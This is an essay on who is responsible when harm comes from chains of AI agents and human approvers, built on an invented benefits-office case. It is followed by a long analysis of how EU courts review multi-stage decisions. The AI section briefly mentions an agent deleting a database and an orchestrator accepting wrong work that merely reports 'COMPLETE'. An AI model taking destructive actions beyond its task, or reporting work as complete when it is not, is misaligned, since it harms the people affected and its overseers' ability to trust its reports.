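# Assigning responsibility when harm emerges from chains of AI agents and human handoffs

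## Chains of AI agents and human handoffs, and what accountability asks of them

A chain of AI agents is a sequence of AI systems, software tools and people, each working on what earlier ones passed on, that ends in one outcome, such as a payment or an official letter. A handoff is the point where one passes work or authority to the next. Companies and public bodies build these chains because specialised agents can divide a task. But this division makes it hard to say who should answer when the outcome harms someone, since often no single agent, tool or person plainly caused it. Large bureaucracies have always had this problem, and so do the European Union's composite procedures, in which authorities from more than one legal system each contribute to a single decision.

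### The parts of a chain

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition. In the agents it describes, a language model plans using written instructions and a memory of earlier exchanges. A tool is software the agent calls to perform an operation, such as searching a database or making a payment. An agent's tools largely determine how much damage it can do. An agent that can only read a benefits file cannot alter it, whatever the model produces, while one that can write to the payment system can cut off a household's income.

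Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input, or side by side, handing off to one another when needed. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or ordinary software, often assigns the work and combines the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a chain of this kind that produces a financial report. The orchestrator, Agent A, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A writes the summary. If C misreads one revenue figure, D will report a wrong trend even though its arithmetic is correct, and A's summary may not reveal the error. IMDA warns of a similar problem in supply chains, where one agent's hallucinated stock figure can lead later agents to order far too much or too little.

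Designers often don't build the orchestrator to catch such errors. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a schematic example from software development in which the orchestrator treats a task as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and at least two confirmations have come in, although work that is wrong can meet all three conditions.

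The last part is the approver, a person who must consent before the chain takes a step. Organisations vary widely in how much approval they require. IMDA's scale runs from a person who approves every step to one who only observes and may audit the actions afterwards. In between, the chain stops for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as a payment above a set amount.

### The benefits example

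In this invented case, a city benefits office uses a chain of agents to look for overpayments. A retrieval agent queries an outside company's lookup tool for the income of a parent who receives a housing benefit, and the tool returns the record of a stranger with the same name who earns more. An assessment agent does not compare the birth date in the record with the one in the city's file, and it calculates an overpayment of 4,800 euros. A drafting agent writes a notice. A caseworker, who sees only a summary, approves it in 20 seconds. A payment agent stops the benefit, and the family falls behind with the rent and loses its flat.

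Five parties might have to answer for this, and each has something to say in its own defence.

| Party | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the language model on which the agents run | Never saw the case and did not choose the task |
| Agent vendor | Built the agents without a birth-date check | The city accepted the design and put a person in charge of approval |
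| Lookup company | Supplied the namesake's record | The record was accurate, and it contained a birth date |
| City | Bought the system, designed the approval step and let an agent stop payments | Relied on the vendor, and an employee approved the notice |
| Caseworker | Approved the notice | The summary showed neither the record nor the birth date |

In the EU AI Act's terms, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. None of the five defences is absurd, but the family can't learn from any of them why it has no flat.

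### Causing, being to blame, being accountable, being liable

People use "responsible" for at least four different things, and much of the confusion about AI agents comes from sliding between them.

The usual test for whether a party caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened but for what that party did or failed to do. The family would still have its flat if the lookup tool had returned the right record, if the assessment agent had compared the birth dates, or if the caseworker had opened the file and noticed the mismatch. The landlord's decision to evict and the city's decision to buy the system also pass the test, so it produces a long list of candidates for responsibility.

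*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm when a faulty action of theirs caused it. On this account, the vendor that left out an obvious check looks blameworthy, but the model developer may have contributed to the harm without being at fault. The agents are only causes. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology and co-author of the paper, compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions.

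*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification of its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor or the family. An actor can be accountable without being at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may designate someone as accountable because of their position, their ability to explain or their wealth. The city would have to explain why the benefit stopped even if all its officials had been careful.

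Liability is a legal duty to make good a harm, and it also does not always fall on whoever is to blame. Under strict liability, a party must pay whether or not it was at fault. The caseworker might deserve some blame but owe the family nothing, if the law makes the employer pay instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook the other parts of responsibility. In the benefits example, if the city paid the family but explained nothing, it would have met a liability without accounting for what happened. Nobody would have found out why a stranger's income was in the file, and the next person with a common name would run the same risk.

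### Many hands

The difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name that comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought that the two usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, both distort it. He proposed instead to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted voluntarily.

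A later essay, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), explains the problems with blaming only the organisation. Its members still suffer many of the consequences, and all of them are treated as equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. The essay also shows that describing the harm more exactly reduces the problem. Perhaps no individual caused a massive oil spill, but it is easier to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, in the benefits example, there is no good answer to who made the family homeless, but there probably is one to who decided to leave the birth date out of the summary. Thompson also limits the use of ignorance as an excuse. An executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's particular act to be responsible, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should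 guard against them. Mixing up two people with the same name is surely one of these patterns.

The harm from an organisational failure can still exceed everything for which individuals could reasonably be blamed. A caseworker's 20 seconds of inattention, for example, is a small fault compared with the loss of someone's home. Thompson therefore moves from responsibility for outcomes to responsibility for design. After a failure, investigators should separate individual errors from structural defects. The organisation should then appoint named people to monitor and repair the structure, so that everyone knows whom to ask if it fails again. Thompson admits the irony that this remedy for the problem of many hands adds more hands. It also depends on investigators being willing to name people. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to, and wrote that "information was not shared",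 which gives little help in working out whose job to redesign.

Computing makes all this harder. Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues restate and bring up to date:

- Many hands. No one in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault as well.
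- "Bugs". Developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat. Once people can say that the computer did it, they stop looking for the humans behind it.
- Ownership without liability. Firms keep the rights to their software and disclaim responsibility for its effects, typically in the terms of service.

Each of these has a counterpart in the benefits example. The vendor can call the missing comparison a bug, the city can tell the family that the system flagged the case, and the lookup company may have a contract clause that disclaims accuracy. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning strengthens the "bug" excuse, because some rate of error is inherent in a statistical model. It also worsens the problem of many hands, because developers build on pre-trained models that many other people helped make. But they consider tracing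 such harms a technical challenge that people can meet, and the benefits example supports them, since the birth dates were in the data all along.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view. It argues that the chain of command limits the problem of many hands in human organisations, but that systems of several agents have no such limit. An orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of the other agents' reasoning, while the agents below it have operational control but no wider context. This is a convincing explanation of why such failures are hard to trace, but it is less convincing about who should answer for them. If agents are like bullets, neither the orchestrator nor its sub-agents can be blamed, and the people and firms around them still have contracts, job descriptions and superiors.

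### The responsibility gap, and who chooses it

The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for responsibility, but Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a situation in which there are none. He argues that people can justly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this makes the operator responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it does not. The manual sets the boundary between the two because it tells the operator what to expect and so transfers control to the operator. Someone who burns down the house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

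Machines that learn while in use don't fit the rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour because the lift had changed its own parameters after delivery. The lift was not necessarily flawed either, because a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept the gap.

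*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of them. That seems too quick, since Matthias held that responsibility requires only enough control, and hardly anyone has complete control of anything, including their own employees. The benefits example is also a weak case of a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted this particular mix-up, but a competent designer would have expected mix-ups of this kind, and one line of code would have stopped it. A responsibility gap exists only when people taking reasonable care could have neither foreseen nor contained the behaviour. Agents may well behave this way, but their involvement in a harm is not enough to show that they did.

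A more basic objection is that people create responsibility gaps. Johnson writes that whether one ever opens "depends on human choices not technological complexity". The argument for the gap treats the choice to release a machine that nobody can fully understand or control and the choice to let nobody answer for it as one. People can make the first choice without the second, since strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control. But Matthias was asking when it is just to hold someone responsible, and the fact that a society can assign responsibility without control does not make doing so always fair. Such responsibility is easier to justify for those who designed the arrangement and profit from it than for a caseworker who did neither.

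Romanchuk and Bondar show how an organisation can make this choice without noticing. They say a responsibility vacuum exists when an irreversible decision has been made and no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. This happens when decisions reach a reviewer much faster than the reviewer can check them. The caseworker could approve 180 notices an hour at 20 seconds each, but could properly check only six if each check took ten minutes. Better tools and training postpone the problem without removing it, because the number of decisions can keep growing while human attention is limited. The argument is a deduction without measurements. It explicitly assumes that every decision needs its own signature, nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole, and the organisation prefers speed to depth. An organisation can change each of these conditions,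 so Romanchuk and Bondar recommend that it redefine the decisions or make someone responsible for the batch or the system.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, offering a proof that accountability in groups of people and agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. This is compatible with Johnson's point, since someone still decides whether to build a group that meets those conditions.

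### The accountability vacuum

Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that several of these problems now occur together. They use the title's term for a condition in which an AI system's capacity for consequential action exceeds the means of attributing responsibility and repairing the harm. They trace it to dispersed causes, to execution too fast for human oversight to intercept, and to missing norms, since existing laws and ethical rules were written for human decisions taken one after another. They also object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers use it for a being that gives itself moral law, and a firm that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour" benefits from the confusion. They insist that when an agent deletes a database, a human defined the permission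 and a human authorised the deployment.

Their essay's diagnosis fits some parts of the benefits example better than others. The causes are certainly spread out. Speed matters too, but only because the city let the payment agent act at once; a month's delay between the notice and the stop would have given the family time to object. The claim about missing norms is the most doubtful of the three, because public authorities had duties towards the people whose benefits they stop long before they had agents, and European courts have dealt for decades with decisions that pass through several people. It is harder to say whether those rules still work when software takes some of the steps.

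The family's lawyer would have to begin with four questions. The first is which act the family can challenge: the notice, the approval, or the assessment behind both. The second is what happened, and whether any record shows that the income belonged to someone else. The third is how to divide responsibility among five parties when a correct step by any one of several would have prevented the harm. The fourth is who pays.

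## How EU courts review a decision made in several stages

When several authorities contribute to one decision, the person it harms must work out which act to challenge, and in which court. EU courts have faced this question for more than forty years, mostly in disputes over competition law, subsidies and banks. Their answer usually depends on which authority had the power to decide the outcome.

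### Two sets of courts, one decision

The European Union has its own authorities, such as the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB), but national authorities carry out much of its law. National courts review the acts of national authorities, and the EU courts (the Court of Justice and the General Court below it) review the acts of EU bodies. The EU courts do this mainly through the action for annulment, in which a claimant asks them to declare an act void. A national court that doubts the validity of an EU act cannot strike it down and has to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the dispute.

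Brito Bastos (2020), in *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law*, calls this arrangement "double exclusivity", a term he takes from the legal scholar Barbara Marchetti. It works as long as each decision has one author. In a composite procedure, however, national and EU authorities handle different stages, and one must finish before the other can act, so neither is the sole author of the final decision. According to Brito Bastos, the division between the courts has barely changed since the 1950s. Legislators have meanwhile introduced composite procedures in fields as different as medicines, banking supervision and fish farming.

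Legal scholars often classify these procedures by whether they start at the national or the EU level. In a bottom-up procedure, a national authority begins the work and an EU authority makes the decision. In a top-down procedure, the EU authority acts first and a national authority completes the work. When that national step is only a formality, Brito Bastos treats the EU decision as the final one.

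Eliantonio (2023), in *Access to Justice in Composite Procedures for the Implementation of EU Law*, argues that such schemes overlook horizontal procedures, in which authorities of different member states deal with each other without an EU body. For example, one country's tax office can ask another's for information, which the other must supply. A procedure can also change type partway through. A company with a licence to sell a medicine in one country can ask other countries to recognise it, but if one of them fears a serious risk to health and the countries cannot agree, the matter goes to the European Medicines Agency. In farm policy, the procedure moves from the member state to the Commission and back, since each state drafts a plan, the Commission approves it and the state then carries it out.

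The courts give less weight to the direction of the procedure than to how much the national authority decides. Brito Bastos distinguishes four roles that this authority can play before an EU authority takes the decision.

| What the national authority does | Example | What it leaves to the EU authority |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a binding act | Finds that a regional food name qualifies for protection | Nothing: the Commission must register the name if nobody has objected |
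| Adopts a provisional act | Suspends sales of a food that may be unsafe | Whether to confirm, amend or reject the suspension |
| Proposes a draft or an assessment | Reports on the risks of a detergent | The whole decision, which may depart completely from the report |
| Forwards documents | Passes on an application to sell genetically modified food | The whole decision |

Binding national acts are extremely rare, so the EU authority determines the decision in nearly all composite procedures. Cases with a binding national act matter because a different court has to hear them.

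### Preparatory acts and the IBM case

The basic rule about preparatory acts comes from a case that involved only one authority, the European Commission. In December 1980 the Commission wrote to IBM that it was opening competition proceedings and enclosed a statement of objections, the document that sets out its charges. The Commission thought that IBM dominated the supply of processors and basic software for its own 360 and 370 computers and had abused that position. For example, it objected that IBM sold memory and software with its processors without pricing them separately, and withheld interface details that makers of compatible products needed.

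Without waiting for a decision, IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both the opening of the proceedings and the statement of objections. It argued that the charges were unclear, that it had too little time to answer them and that the commissioners had not decided on these steps together.

The Court rejected the action without examining these complaints. In *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981), it held that a claimant can challenge a measure only if its binding legal effects clearly alter the claimant's legal position. In principle, the form of the measure does not matter. The statement of objections did not oblige IBM to change how it sold computers. It showed IBM that it ran a real risk of a fine, but the Court regarded this as a factual consequence, not a legal effect.

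An early step can be open to challenge if it changes someone's rights on its own, as a different letter from the same department could. Under the competition rules of the time, a company that notified an agreement to the Commission was protected from fines, but it could lose that protection when the Commission wrote to it with the results of a preliminary examination. In 1967 the Court treated such a letter as a decision that companies could challenge, although the Commission had not finished its investigation.

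The Commission defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that no administrative procedure could work if companies could go to court at every stage. Companies would suffer too, because they would have to contest each unfavourable step or accept it as binding. The Commission also had to reconsider its case once IBM replied, and it might add to its charges or clarify them. A court that intervened earlier would have to guess how the procedure would develop, but after the final decision it could see whether a defect had made any difference.

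IBM replied that early review protects the right to be heard and makes a court less likely to annul the final decision on procedural grounds. This objection is serious, because a company that is right about a defect in the first month may have to defend itself for years before a court hears its complaint. The rule is acceptable only if the company can still rely on the defect when it challenges the final decision, and later cases confirmed that it can. In *Cimenteries CBR SA, Blue Circle Industries plc* (1992), a case report in the free legal database BAILII, cement companies complained that the Commission had refused to show them its full charges and its entire file. The court held that they could not challenge the refusal by itself but could rely on any breach of their rights of defence in an action against the final decision.

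### Who was free to decide otherwise

In the IBM case, the same court could have reviewed the earlier steps when hearing a challenge to the final decision. This may not be possible in a composite procedure, because a national authority over which the EU courts have no jurisdiction may have taken the earlier step. The Court of Justice decides which court must review that step by asking whether the EU authority had discretion, meaning the legal power to depart from the national authority's proposal.

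Oleificio Borelli, an Italian olive-oil company, applied in 1988 for European farm-fund money to build an oil mill in Liguria, as Vanhamme (1994) recounts in *Case C-97/91, Oleificio Borelli Spa v. Commission of the European Communities*. The Commission could award the money only if the competent national authority gave a favourable opinion. The region of Liguria at first supported the mill, but the Commission preferred other applications. When the application came up again in 1990, the region gave a negative opinion, which prevented the Commission from paying. Borelli challenged both the Commission's refusal and the region's opinion before the Court of Justice, and claimed damages. The Court declared that it had no jurisdiction over the region, which left the Commission as the only defendant.

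Borelli's real complaint was about the region's opinion, and the Commission had done the only thing it could lawfully do. The Court held in 1992 that it had no power to review a national act, so it could not annul the Commission's decision because of a defect in the opinion. Since this could have left the company without any remedy, the Court required national courts to review a binding national act of this kind on the same terms as any definitive measure by the same authority. An Italian court could not refuse to hear Borelli's case merely because the opinion was one step in a longer procedure.

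The history of the application also shows that the test applies to the particular act rather than its label. Liguria's opinion was binding if it was negative, because the Commission then had no choice, but not if it was favourable, because the Commission could still choose other projects, as it did the first time.

The opposite situation arose in a dispute about Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister. Since the 1990s Berlusconi had held about 30% of Mediolanum, a financial company that controlled a bank, through his company Fininvest. After his conviction for tax fraud, the Bank of Italy and the Italian insurance supervisor found that he no longer met the reputation requirement for large shareholders, so Fininvest had to sell everything above 9.999%. In March 2016 the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the Bank of Italy's decision because it had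 applied new reputation rules to a holding that predated them.

Meanwhile the bank had absorbed its parent company, and Fininvest now owned a large stake in the bank itself. The Bank of Italy and the ECB considered that this required a new authorisation. The Bank of Italy sent the ECB a proposal to oppose the acquisition, and the ECB did so in October 2016.

Berlusconi and Fininvest asked the General Court to annul the ECB's decision. Leiden Law Blog's *Berlusconi v Bank of Italy* reports that they also challenged the Bank of Italy's preparatory acts in two Italian courts, the regional administrative court for Lazio and the Consiglio di Stato. In the Consiglio di Stato, they used a special action for enforcing final judgments and argued that the proposal was void because it violated the March 2016 ruling. The Consiglio di Stato asked the Court of Justice who had jurisdiction.

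The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice alone has jurisdiction to determine whether the legality* (2018), distinguishes two cases by whether the national act binds the EU institution. If the act is binding and the institution has little or no discretion, national courts rule on defects in that act, as in *Borelli*. If the act is not binding and the EU institution alone takes the final decision, the EU courts review that decision and any defect in the national steps that could affect its validity. National courts may not review those steps.

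The ECB had discretion. The Senato della Repubblica's *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea (Grande Sezione)* (2019), the Italian Senate's copy of the judgment, quotes the rules. The national supervisor assesses the acquisition and submits a draft decision to the ECB at least 15 working days before the deadline. The ECB then decides based on its own assessment and the draft.

The Court excluded national courts mainly because two sets of judges might disagree. An Italian court could have declared the proposal void while the General Court upheld the ECB decision based on it. The Court also relied on the duty of sincere cooperation between the Union and its member states. The exclusion applied even though the Consiglio di Stato was hearing an action to enforce its own final judgment. The hardest consequence of the ruling is that a court that had already decided the matter in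 Berlusconi's favour could no longer examine whether the Bank of Italy had obeyed its judgment.

The test is whether an authority has the legal power to depart from a draft, so on this reasoning it would not matter if the ECB had followed every draft it ever received. The test is easy to apply because a lawyer can usually find the answer in the legislation. But it also means that an authority may have to answer in full for a decision that its staff adopted almost unchanged from someone else's draft.

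Lawyers Week's *C-512/22 P Fininvest v ECB and Others* reports that the Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in September 2024. According to the news site Eunews, the judges found that the ECB had made an error of law, because Berlusconi had merely continued to own a stake acquired much earlier. The single review therefore gave Fininvest a remedy, but almost eight years after the ECB's decision.

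In December 2019, in *Iccrea Banca* (C-414/18), the Court extended the *Berlusconi* rule to the contributions that banks pay into a European fund for dealing with failing banks. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, calculates these contributions, while national authorities supply it with data and collect the money. Only the EU courts can therefore review errors that a national authority makes in preparing the calculation. The rule thus covers agencies as well as institutions such as the ECB, and supporting work as well as formal proposals.

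### How a defect passes to the final act

A final act can be unlawful because a preparatory act behind it was defective, which lawyers call derivative illegality. A claimant who could not challenge a draft or an opinion on its own can therefore raise its defects in court later, by challenging the final act.

A defect at an earlier stage matters only if it is, in the words of the Court of Justice of the European Union, "such as to affect the validity" of the final decision. Suppose a national supervisor wrongly wrote in its draft that an investor had a second conviction, and the ECB refused permission because of that conviction. The error would have passed into the ECB's decision. If the ECB had instead checked the court records, noticed the error and refused permission because of the first conviction alone, the investor would struggle to show that the error affected the outcome.

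Derivative illegality does not apply in a *Borelli* situation, because an EU court that annulled the Commission's refusal on the ground that Liguria's opinion was unlawful would in effect be reviewing the region's act, which it has no power to do. The claimant has to challenge the opinion in a national court. Even where the EU courts can examine a national step, they apply EU law and not national law, so some breaches of national law escape review by both sets of courts.

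### When the final act is an endorsement

The discretion test determines which court reviews a national step, but not which act is final when one EU body writes a decision and another has to approve it. The Court of Justice faced that question in *Commission v SRB* (C-551/22 P), a case about the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular.

When a large bank in the EU's banking union fails, the Single Resolution Board can "resolve" it, which means restructuring or selling it under special rules instead of leaving it to ordinary insolvency. The board does this if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no alternative measure is available, and resolution is necessary in the public interest. It adopts a resolution scheme that sets out what will happen to the bank. The scheme takes effect only if the Commission endorses it and, for certain points, the Council of the EU does not object. On 7 June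 2017 the board adopted a scheme for Banco Popular, and the Commission endorsed it the same day.

Two foundations, one Spanish and one German, asked the General Court to annul the board's scheme but did not challenge the Commission's endorsement of it. The General Court accepted in 2022 that they could do this. The Commission appealed, and on 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice agreed that the foundations had challenged the wrong act. Under that ruling, the Commission itself must defend the resolution in court.

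According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's case-law digest for that month, the judges looked at the scheme's content, the context in which the board adopted it and the board's powers. On content, they found that the scheme could have no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it.

In this context, the Court referred back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission. In *Meroni* the Court allowed an institution to delegate precisely defined executive powers, because a court can check their use against objective criteria. It ruled out delegating a wide discretion to make economic policy, because this would bring about an "actual transfer of responsibility" to a body that the Treaties did not create for the purpose. The High Authority had kept only the power to refuse its approval, and the Court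 held that this was not enough to prevent such a transfer.

A bare veto would therefore not have saved the system for failing banks, but the Commission has more than that. Its observer at the board's meetings may join in the debates and see all the documents. Once the Commission receives a scheme, it has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary aspects. Within the first 12 hours, it can also propose that the Council object to the scheme because resolution is not in the public interest, or that the Council approve or reject a material change to the amount the scheme takes from the resolution fund. If the Commission or the Council objects to a discretionary aspect and gives reasons, the board must rewrite the scheme accordingly within eight hours. If the Council objects on public interest grounds, the resolution stops and the bank is subject to winding up under national law.

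The Court of Justice concluded that the Commission's endorsement helped to determine the content of the scheme as well as its entry into force. The General Court had separated the discretionary aspects, on which the Commission has a say, from the technical ones. The Court of Justice rejected that distinction for schemes that the Commission endorses in full, because the two are "inextricably linked". The Commission had also declared that it agreed with the scheme's content and with the board's reasons for thinking resolution necessary, and only its endorsement had definitively fixed the outcome.

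This reasoning rests on the Commission's power to change the scheme and its declared agreement, regardless of how closely its officials had studied the scheme in the hours they had. The rule prevents the body that makes the final decision from blaming the body that wrote the text, though it may seem harsh on the Commission. Someone who challenges the endorsement can argue that the underlying scheme was unlawful, and the law treats the board's information and grounds as the Commission's own.

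Seven years after the collapse, the Court held the foundations' case inadmissible. The regulation on bank resolution appeared to allow actions against the board's decisions, and in a 2021 judgment the Court had described a resolution scheme as something the EU courts could review. But the Court ruled that a regulation cannot alter the remedies in the Treaty, and that the 2021 judgment concerned the ECB's finding that a bank was failing, which is itself only a preparatory act. Aeris Invest, a company whose appeal is the subject of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024), had been more cautious and challenged both the scheme and the endorsement.

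The Court applied the rule again on 15 May 2025, in a case about the failure of the Croatian subsidiary of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The subsidiary ran short of cash as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days the ECB found that it was failing, the board drew up two valuation reports and a scheme to sell its shares to another bank, and the Commission endorsed the scheme. The Russian parent asked the EU courts to annul the reports, the scheme and the endorsement, and lost on all three.

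In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held, citing *Commission v SRB*, that nobody could challenge the scheme. The General Court had left that question open. The regulation rules out a separate challenge to the valuation reports.

The endorsement could be challenged in court, but not by the parent bank. Someone challenging a decision that is not addressed to them must show that it directly affects their legal situation and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. The parent, a Russian bank, owned the Croatian bank through an Austrian company, so it had no right of its own to the Croatian bank's dividends or to take part in its management. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the fall in value of the parent's shares in the Austrian company as an economic effect, not a legal one. The Court gave a second judgment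 on the same day, also on an appeal by the parent, with the same headings.

### When the board decides alone

The board can sometimes take a final decision, however, as the Court made clear on 11 December 2025 in a case about ABLV, a Latvian bank. In February 2018 the United States Treasury proposed to designate ABLV as an institution of primary money-laundering concern, and the bank could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail. On the same day the board decided not to resolve it, because resolution was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the board had no power to take such a formal decision.

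The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026) explains why the argument failed. The regulation requires endorsement of a resolution scheme, but not of a decision not to adopt one. That decision ends the procedure, and national authorities need to know the outcome. The Court added that its findings in *Commission v SRB* related only to resolution schemes, and that it had never held that the board could not adopt any act with legal effects of its own.

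*Meroni* did not prevent the board from refusing a scheme on its own either. To refuse, the board need only find that a condition is missing, whereas to adopt a scheme it must decide whether the conditions are met and then choose the tools, which involves weighing financial stability against the interests of shareholders, creditors and national budgets. A refusal also commits no money and imposes no measures; it only ends the board's procedure. The Single Resolution Board welcomed the confirmation that it can take such decisions "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

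The distinction follows from the legislation, but it is less clear-cut than the Court suggests. Deciding whether a resolution is in the public interest requires judgment, whichever way the board decides. The Council can overrule the board's finding that a resolution is in the public interest, but no other institution has to confirm a finding that it is not. The owners of a failing bank may also care more about what happens to the bank than about whether the board spent any money. They can still go to court under the ruling, because a board that decides alone must defend its own decision, as it did here.

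### Applying the rules to a new case

The steps below apply where at least one EU body takes part. Purely horizontal procedures are harder because, as Eliantonio points out, a court in one member state cannot refer a question to a court in another.

1. List the steps in order and find the one that fixed the outcome and changed someone's legal position. Ignore what the documents are called. A step after which the authority could still change its mind is normally preparatory.
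2. Check whether that act needed another body's approval to take effect. If the approving body could change the content, and endorsed all of it, challenge the approval, as in *Commission v SRB*. If the law requires no approval, challenge the act itself, as in *ABLV*. In case of doubt, challenge both.
3. See who adopted the final act. If it was an EU body, go to the EU courts. If it was a national authority, go to a national court, which must refer any serious doubt about the validity of an earlier EU act to the Court of Justice.
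4. If the final act comes from an EU body but the mistake lies in an earlier national step, ask whether the EU body was legally free to depart from that step. If it was, raise the mistake in the EU courts against the final act and show that it could have affected the result, as in *Berlusconi*. If it was not, challenge the national step in a national court, as in *Borelli*.
5. Make sure that the final act changes the claimant's own legal position. A loss in the value of an investment was not enough for Sberbank.

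## Where review of multi-stage EU decisions leaves gaps

The rules on which act to challenge and in which court work best when an EU body takes the final decision, the earlier steps are formal documents and the complaint concerns EU law. If any of these conditions is missing, there may be no court that can examine the step that went wrong, or the claimant may have to bring cases in two countries.

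### Breaches of national law

EU legislation that creates a composite procedure rarely regulates the national stage completely. National administrative law covers the rest, such as how many members of a committee must be present, which officials must withdraw because of a conflict of interest and whom the authority must consult. Brito Bastos argues that in most composite procedures no court can enforce these rules:

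1. Under the 2018 *Berlusconi* ruling, national courts may not review a national draft that does not bind the EU body. In a purely national procedure, a court that declines to review a draft can still consider it when it reviews the final decision, but here the final decision goes to a different court.
2. The EU courts may not apply national law. They treat it as a fact, not as law that they enforce, and they have held that a claimant cannot rely on a national provision to annul an EU measure.
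3. A breach of purely national law therefore escapes both.

His example is a planned fish farm in Portuguese waters that would raise a non-native species and might affect the environment of other countries. Portugal's Ministry of the Sea assesses the application and sends a draft decision to the Commission, which may reject it. The EU regulation has no rule on whether the ministry must hear the people affected, but Portuguese law entitles municipalities to be heard on matters such as public health and the environment. If the ministry ignores a municipality, its draft is unlawful in Portugal. But Portuguese courts cannot review the draft and EU courts cannot apply the Portuguese rule, so no court can enforce the municipality's right to be heard.

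The legal scholar Giorgio Gaja proposed in 2000 that the Court of Justice should examine every question relevant to the validity of an EU act, including questions of national law. Brito Bastos concedes that the Court has stretched its jurisdiction before, by reviewing acts of the European Parliament and of EU agencies without a clear basis in the Treaties, but he rejects the proposal on grounds of uniformity and autonomy. If the Court annulled the fish-farm permit because nobody heard the municipality, an identical permit would remain valid in a country whose municipalities have no right to be heard. Autonomy means that only EU law can determine whether an EU act is valid. Allowing a national draft to invalidate the Commission's decision would bring national law into the EU system.

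The argument from autonomy is hard to answer as the law stands, but the argument from uniformity seems weaker. Municipalities already have different rights in different countries because the EU legislature left this stage to national law, and annulling the permit would only give effect to that choice. Brito Bastos considers the outcome irreconcilable with the rule of law but unavoidable under the present Treaties.

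He finds three partial exceptions. The first concerns rights that exist in both legal systems, such as the right to be heard. In *Mediocurso*, an EU funding case that Eliantonio discusses in a later book chapter, *Composite Procedures, the Violation of Fundamental Rights*, national authorities had heard the applicants but seemed to have given them too little time to respond. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's final decision. But the EU courts enforce only the EU version of the right, so this exception would not help a municipality whose national law gives it a stronger one. The second may cover the ECB, which must apply national laws that transpose EU directives, though it is unclear whether these laws include general rules of administrative procedure. Under the third, the EU courts might annul a decision if the national authority plainly had no power to act. In a case about a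 list of suspected terrorists, the General Court checked whether the British Home Secretary was the competent authority under national law.

A more ambitious repair is the "reverse" preliminary reference, which would let the Court of Justice ask a national court about national law. The Court cannot do this at present, although national courts can ask it about EU law. Brito Bastos describes a version in which the national court would explain how to interpret and apply its own rules. Eliantonio describes a stronger version, in which it would rule on the validity of the national act. Brito Bastos doubts that references would be enough, because the Court of Justice would also need the power to annul an EU decision on the basis of the answer. This would require a Treaty change, which every member state would have to agree to.

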